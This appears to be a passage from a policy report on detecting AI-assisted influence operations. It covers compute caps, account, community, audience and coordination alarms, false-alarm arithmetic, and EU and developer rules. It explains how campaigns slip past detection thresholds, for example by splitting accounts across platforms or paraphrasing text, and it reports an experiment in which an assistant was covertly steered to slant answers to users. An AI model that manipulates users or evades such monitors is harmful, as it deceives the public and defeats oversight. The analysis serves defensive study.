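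Identity checks would inconvenience operators who have to hide and need rented machines, but they are a weak obstacle for companies with legal names and bank accounts. The French advertising agency, the Turkish firm and IntelEye could presumably have passed one, and so might a front organisation with real employees, like the Russian-run research centre. A record of who paid would still help investigators afterwards. This fits the view of Schroeder and colleagues that technical defences should aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, since nobody can expect to stop them all.

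Caps and identity checks don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that many small open models can run on a laptop. If a laptop handles 50 tokens a second, it can write for 43 of the accounts, and about 23 laptops can write for all 1,000. A million long conversations would need about 100 laptops if they were spread over a month, and over 3,000 if they all took place in a day. Most operators would have to rent that many machines from a cloud provider, so a cap with identity checks would be most useful against a campaign that tries to talk to very many people at short notice.

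### One agent in the right place

No cap on computing power would stop the Iranian operators who placed nearly 100 articles under invented names. If each article ran to 1,500 words and went through ten drafts, the articles took about 2 million tokens in total, spread over more than a year. That many tokens cost $1 on GPT-6 Luna and $100 on GPT-6 Astra, and many office workers and students use more. A cap would not stop the Russian organiser at the radio station in Bangui either, because a script for an hour of radio is only about 12,000 tokens long. Both operations could also have hired a writer and used no computing power.

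In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the steered assistant's sentences about basic income came to roughly 170,000 words over eight weeks, which would cost about $11 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The assistant would have answered those users anyway, so the steering added almost nothing to its use of computing power. A cap on the company's computing power would reduce how many people it could serve without making the assistant's answers any less slanted.

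Training thresholds do apply to this case in one way. The companies with the most popular assistants build models far above the EU threshold, so the EU can require them to assess whether their models could manipulate people, including through instructions the company itself writes. This duty is the same whether the assistant has a thousand users or a hundred million.

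## What monitoring should count

A cap on computing power wouldn't stop a single well-placed agent, so somebody has to notice what it is doing. Platforms, AI developers and researchers already look for influence operations, but each sees only part of a campaign. An automatic alarm also needs a threshold, and the choice of what to count determines which campaigns it will find.

A defender could use any of four alarms:

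- An account alarm goes off when one person or organisation controls too many accounts.
- A community alarm goes off when accounts under common control make up too large a share of a group.
- An audience alarm goes off when a hidden operator gains access to a person or outlet with a large following.
- A coordination alarm goes off when accounts agree with one another, or act at the same moment, more often than independent people would.

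### Who can see what

Platforms are best placed to run an account alarm because they hold the login records. An AI developer can sometimes see how many accounts an operator runs. Anthropic could tell that a Turkish firm ran about a thousand fake accounts because the firm used Claude to build the dashboards that managed them. Outside researchers must infer common control from traces such as shared hosting, and regulators mostly depend on what companies report.

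An alarm triggered by the number of accounts detects large networks but misses small campaigns, and also large ones that look small on each platform. If an operator has 400 accounts on each of five platforms, or 2,000 in total, an alarm set at 1,000 would not go off on any of them unless the platforms compared their records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that this kind of activity seldom stays on one platform.

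The number of accounts also doesn't show whether anyone follows them. The damage in Truong and colleagues' simulations depended on both, so a platform could add up the number of real followers each suspect account has. A thousand accounts with 10 real followers each would score 10,000, and twenty accounts with 5,000 each would score 100,000.

For a community alarm, a platform has to work out which accounts are run together and divide their number by the size of the group they post in. Moderators can see who joins and who writes, but not who controls the accounts. Researchers can usually do the calculation only for public groups. AI developers can hardly do it, because a request for 50 comments rarely includes the number of real people in the group that will read them.

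This alarm detects campaigns that try to change what a small group regards as normal, which might take anywhere from a few percent of the members to more than a third. It misses campaigns that spread their accounts thinly over a whole country. In groups where most members never post, the platform would need to measure the share of posts as well as the share of members.

The same method could detect harassment. If a reporter normally gets 50 replies a day and one day gets another 200 from linked accounts, those accounts supply 80% of that day's replies. Speed matters because Schroeder and colleagues warn in *Science* that the target may have left public life by the time anyone has distinguished an AI campaign from real criticism.

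An alarm that triggers when a campaign gains an audience is harder to build because most ways of gaining an audience are legitimate. Freelancers write to editors every day, and pages change owners. A platform can see that a page with a million followers has new managers, or that a popular user has reshared a post from a suspect account, but it can't see an invented journalist's email to a newspaper. The AI developer may see that email while the operator is drafting it, and the editor can check whether the journalist exists.

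An alarm triggered by audience size would find the operations that seem to have reached the most people, but it would miss a thousand accounts that no prominent person notices.

### How unlikely is unlikely?

Platforms can run a coordination alarm on all their data, and researchers can run one on public posts. Developers can look for matching instructions, as when Anthropic found operators reusing doctrine files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

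The French advertising agency's news sites revealed their coordination by publishing nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. If five independent sites each publish an article on the same event at a random minute of the same day, the chance that all five appear within three minutes is about one in ten billion. If a news agency's alert prompts all five to publish at random times within the next ten minutes, the chance is about 3%. A coordination alarm therefore requires a good estimate of how often independent people act at nearly the same time, which changes from one news event to the next.

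Language models have made text less useful as a sign of a campaign. *TeleTwin* (2026), which builds a Telegram simulation for testing detectors, points out that every message in a campaign can now be a different paraphrase or translation. It also cites a study in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network run by language models.

Researchers are looking for signs of these campaigns that don't depend on wording. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues suggest checking whether accounts divide up tasks, whether they change their framing of an issue together, and whether other accounts take over the work after a platform removes some of them. They would score each sign by degree, since a campaign can be more or less like a swarm. They also want detectors tested separately in each language and dialect, because a detector that works in English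 may fail in another.

The choice of sign can matter enormously. *Topological collapse*, a study of a platform where AI agents post to one another, used four signs to look for "puppets", meaning agents that a single operator runs as a group. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) gives these counts for 174,458 agents:

| Sign | Agents flagged |
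|---|---|
| More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Three or more posts in a row, each less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Nearly identical text | 80,960 |
| More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |
| At least one of the four | 115,232 |

A defender who looked only at heavy posting would have found about one in 280 of the flagged agents. The researchers checked 200 flagged agents by hand and judged 94% to be puppets, but that check doesn't show how many puppets they missed. Posts less than a second apart show that software was posting, but on a platform made for AI agents, that is weak evidence of a shared operator.

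### Three groups and one journalist

Suppose an operator puts 20 fake accounts into each of three groups with 200 real members, so that 9% of each group is fake. A community alarm set at 5% goes off in all three groups, and would have done so at the eleventh fake account in each. An account alarm set at 1,000 does not go off, because the operator has only 60 accounts. It still would not go off if the operator did the same in 49 groups, with 980 fake accounts among 9,800 real people.

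A second operator spreads 1,200 accounts across a platform with 10 million real users. A third invents one journalist and places articles in a dozen outlets.

| Campaign | Account alarm (1,000) | Community alarm (5%) | Audience alarm | Coordination alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 accounts in each of three groups | Silent (60) | Goes off (9%) | Silent | Depends on how alike they behave |
| 1,200 scattered accounts | Goes off | Silent (0.01%) | Silent | Depends on how alike they behave |
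| One invented journalist | Silent | Silent | Goes off if an editor or developer checks | Silent |

Lowering the account alarm to 60 would catch the first operator, but it would also flag a supermarket chain with a page for every branch. It still wouldn't catch the journalist, because that case involves only one account.

The account and community alarms suit communities of different sizes. Both go off at the same point in a community with 19,000 real members, where 1,000 fake accounts make up 5% of the total. In smaller communities the community alarm goes off first. In larger ones it soon becomes useless as size increases, since reaching 5% of a community with 10 million real members would take about 526,000 fake accounts. In a group with ten real members, a single fake account makes up 9%, so a sensible rule would also require a minimum of perhaps five linked accounts.

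The figures of 1,000 and 5% are illustrations, and there is little research to support better ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of mathematical methods for checking information, found no work on whether a given number of fake accounts can force an outcome whatever the platform's moderation policy, although computer scientists have tools that could address the question. For now, platforms that set a threshold are relying on judgement.

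### How many alarms would be false

Influence operations are rare compared with ordinary online activity, so even an accurate alarm will produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a platform has 100,000 groups, 100 of which contain a hidden campaign. An alarm that detects 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of the clean groups will flag 90 groups with campaigns and 999 without, so about 92% of its alerts will be false.

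- In the 100 groups with a campaign, it goes off 90 times.
- In the 99,900 clean groups, it goes off 999 times.

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. If a reviewer needs an hour per alarm, checking all 1,089 takes more than half a year of full-time work.

Requiring a second alarm would help a great deal if the two alarms' errors were unrelated. With the same error rates, 81 of the campaigns and 10 of the clean groups would set off both, and 89% of the double alarms would be correct. But the errors are probably related, because a real protest group recruits many members at once and also posts in unison. If the second alarm goes off for 20% of the clean groups that the first one flagged, about 200 clean groups set off both, and only 29% of the double alarms are correct.

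The 94% accuracy in the study of AI agents has the same weakness. About two-thirds of the agents there were puppets, and judging from the published counts, at least 10% of the others were wrongly flagged. If the same method caught every puppet on a platform where one account in 1,000 was a puppet, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, about 1% of the accounts it flagged would be puppets. People don't post twice a second, so the error rate among them would differ, but an accuracy figure from one platform can't be carried over to another.

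The false alarms would also fall mostly on campaigners. Suppose 2% of the clean groups are busy campaigning groups, and the alarm wrongly goes off in 40% of those but only 0.2% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is still about 1%, but about four-fifths of the false alarms are in campaigning groups.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that testing bot detectors on randomly chosen users makes the detectors look better than they are, because most of those users are easy to tell from bots. It recommends testing detectors on harmless people who post as often as bots do. It also recommends training a detector on one election and testing it on later discussions or on another platform.

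The response to an alarm should depend on these numbers. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues propose an optional "AI shield", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. Labels based on the single alarm above would mark about 11 clean groups for every group with a campaign. An alarm that is right 8% of the time can be a good reason for a person to investigate, but not to label or remove anyone.

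### What European rules require

The Digital Services Act, the main European law on platforms, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). This threshold counts the platform's users, not the size of a campaign. The duties therefore cover three infiltrated groups on a very large platform but not the same three groups on a small forum.

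Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), very large online platforms must assess the serious risks their services create for society at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider deliberate manipulation, including the use of fake accounts and automation. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request. The law doesn't specify how many fake accounts, or what share of a group, should count as a serious risk.

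Platforms therefore have a lot of freedom in what they look for. EFF, a digital rights group, read TikTok's own risk assessment and found eight pages on elections and civic debate that never mentioned coordinated fake accounts. The Commission's investigation of TikTok focused on that risk.

Pressure also comes from two other sources. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which companies sign voluntarily, became part of the Digital Services Act's framework on 1 July 2025, so auditors can now check whether the signatories keep their promises. The European Board for Digital Services also has to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the first overview as largely a descriptive compilation whose use of sources is hard to trace. Regulators could use the yearly overview to compare alarm figures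 between platforms, but they would first have to ask for comparable figures.

The AI Act separately requires people and companies that publish deepfakes to disclose that the material is AI-generated. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Covert operators won't label their own material, so the duty is mainly useful because it gives investigators a simple breach to point to.

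### What AI developers have agreed to watch

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to covering both numbers and placement. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Under that definition, 1,000 accounts talking to a nation and one agent writing to a dozen board members can both be serious. The code also lists features that make a risk more serious, including wide reach and the ability of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm.

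CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must always assess this risk, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Under the code, they write scenarios, test their models, keep monitoring after release, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Partnership for Democracy argues in its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) that the definition is too general and that the list should name specific threats to elections, such as synthetic calls that discourage people from voting.

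The code is weaker on reporting. It requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten, but it has no category for influence operations. The closest match is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which developers must report within 15 days, and a company could reasonably doubt whether a network of fake news sites qualifies.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a capability level for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably cause severe harm by doing so. If a model reaches this level, the company must make a documented case that its protections are adequate before releasing it publicly. DeepMind calls the level exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such a model,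 partly because harm from manipulation would build up more slowly and society could defend itself.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests models for manipulation. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to material without AI or to a model, with or without explicit instructions to steer them. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour again. They record both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

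In the accounting formula, these tests measure the change per person reached. They can't measure how many people a campaign would reach, and the invented journalists would have gained little from a more persuasive model. Under its rules, DeepMind does consider how widely it will release a model. It also considers what other public models can do, so a persuasive model from a less careful company could make DeepMind's release look less risky.

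In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles the most severe risks. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk.

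OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, explicitly including influence operations, as one of four serious risks. It defines tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may be a better defence than testing beforehand.

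For influence operations, that argument fits most of the evidence. Reach comes mainly from the operator's accounts, outlets and contacts, and nobody can measure those before a model is on sale. Monitoring also sometimes works. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that one user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, and OpenAI learned of a much larger covert effort from them. But without tiers, OpenAI hasn't committed to holding back a model at any level of manipulative ability.

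### Pooling what each defender sees

Developers usually see the planning of an operation but not its audience, and platforms have the opposite problem. To find out what happened to the invented journalist, someone would need the developer's record of the drafts, the editors' emails and the platforms' figures on who saw the articles.

In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to bring such evidence together. It would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions, with no single headquarters in charge. Its members would

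1. agree on common standards of evidence;
2. collect a narrow set of data that protects people's privacy;
3. let approved researchers analyse the data in a secure setting;
4. combine the data with reports from journalists, civil society and whistleblowers; and
5. publish incident reports that they have verified.

An impartial international body would investigate severe cases that cross borders. The observatory wouldn't punish anyone, but national regulators could use its reports when deciding on penalties. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues suggest regional versions that would give early warning before elections and ceasefire talks. The African Union and the regional blocs ECOWAS and IGAD could run these, since they already coordinate election observation or cybersecurity.

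The proposal doesn't specify what an incident report should contain. To be more useful than a rating on the Breakout Scale, a report would have to state how many accounts the operation ran, how many real people saw its material, the largest share of any one group that the operation reached, and which outlets or prominent people carried its material. Researchers could then compare large networks with well-placed agents. They would still need records of failed operations and of how investigators found each one.

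Nobody has built the observatory yet, and its value depends on companies sharing data they now keep private. Anthropic already gives platforms and researchers technical traces of the operations it finds, which suggests that some companies would cooperate. Sharing figures on real audiences would be a bigger step, since those figures also show how well the platform's defences worked.

### Privacy, activists and profit

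Privacy advocates can object that these alarms require more surveillance. A community alarm requires linking accounts inside private groups, and a developer must examine what customers write to notice an invented journalist. Checking that every account belongs to a real person could be worse. Schroeder and colleagues point out in *Science* that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks create their own risks, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Their paper on Africa cites research on opponents of the Egyptian government, who used accounts without personal information and deleted posts to reduce the risk of arrest.

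Much of the monitoring doesn't require names. To run an account or community alarm, a platform needs to know that 20 accounts have the same controller, not who the controller is, and it can report the total without listing the members. Schroeder and colleagues also favour letting people prove that they are real while posting under a pseudonym, with strong legal protection against unmasking. This answers the objection fairly well for large platforms in countries with independent courts, but less well where the government can force a company to reveal the names.

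Another objection is that real activists also run campaigns. They recruit friends, agree on slogans and post on the same day. Di Marco and colleagues note that memes and hashtags can also align people's behaviour without a plan. Of the four alarms, the coordination alarm is the most likely to flag such people by mistake. An account alarm is much less likely to do so, since 500 activists with one account each have 500 controllers.

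Schroeder and colleagues propose looking for hidden control and coordination, not judging the content of posts, so that nobody has to rule on which opinions are true. Companies would have to tell people promptly when they flag an account, people could contest mistakes, and independent auditors would check the detectors. These safeguards would help activists who use their own accounts, but some cases would remain difficult. Iranian state bodies used dozens of real activists to spread their material, and a Californian company collected emails in the names of real residents. In cases like these, the wrongdoing is hiding who directs the campaign or using people's names without consent, which counting accounts will not reveal.

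Finally, platforms may not want to find all their fake accounts. Fake accounts raise the activity figures that advertisers pay for, and users often don't leave in protest because they can't tell these accounts from people. Platforms have a reason to act if fake accounts start driving real users away, but Schroeder and colleagues expect that they would then reduce fake activity only to a tolerable level.

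They suggest making fakes less profitable. Platforms would publish audited figures on bot traffic, earn nothing from content that swarms spread, and leave fake engagement out of their rankings. Advertising markets and app stores could drop platforms that refuse. Independent researchers would also get access to platform data, so the public wouldn't have to rely on the platforms' own counts.

A government could also use rules that strong to punish a platform for other reasons. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this, and their paper on Africa gives an example of retaliation against moderation. During Uganda's 2021 election, the government blocked social media after a platform removed government-linked accounts.
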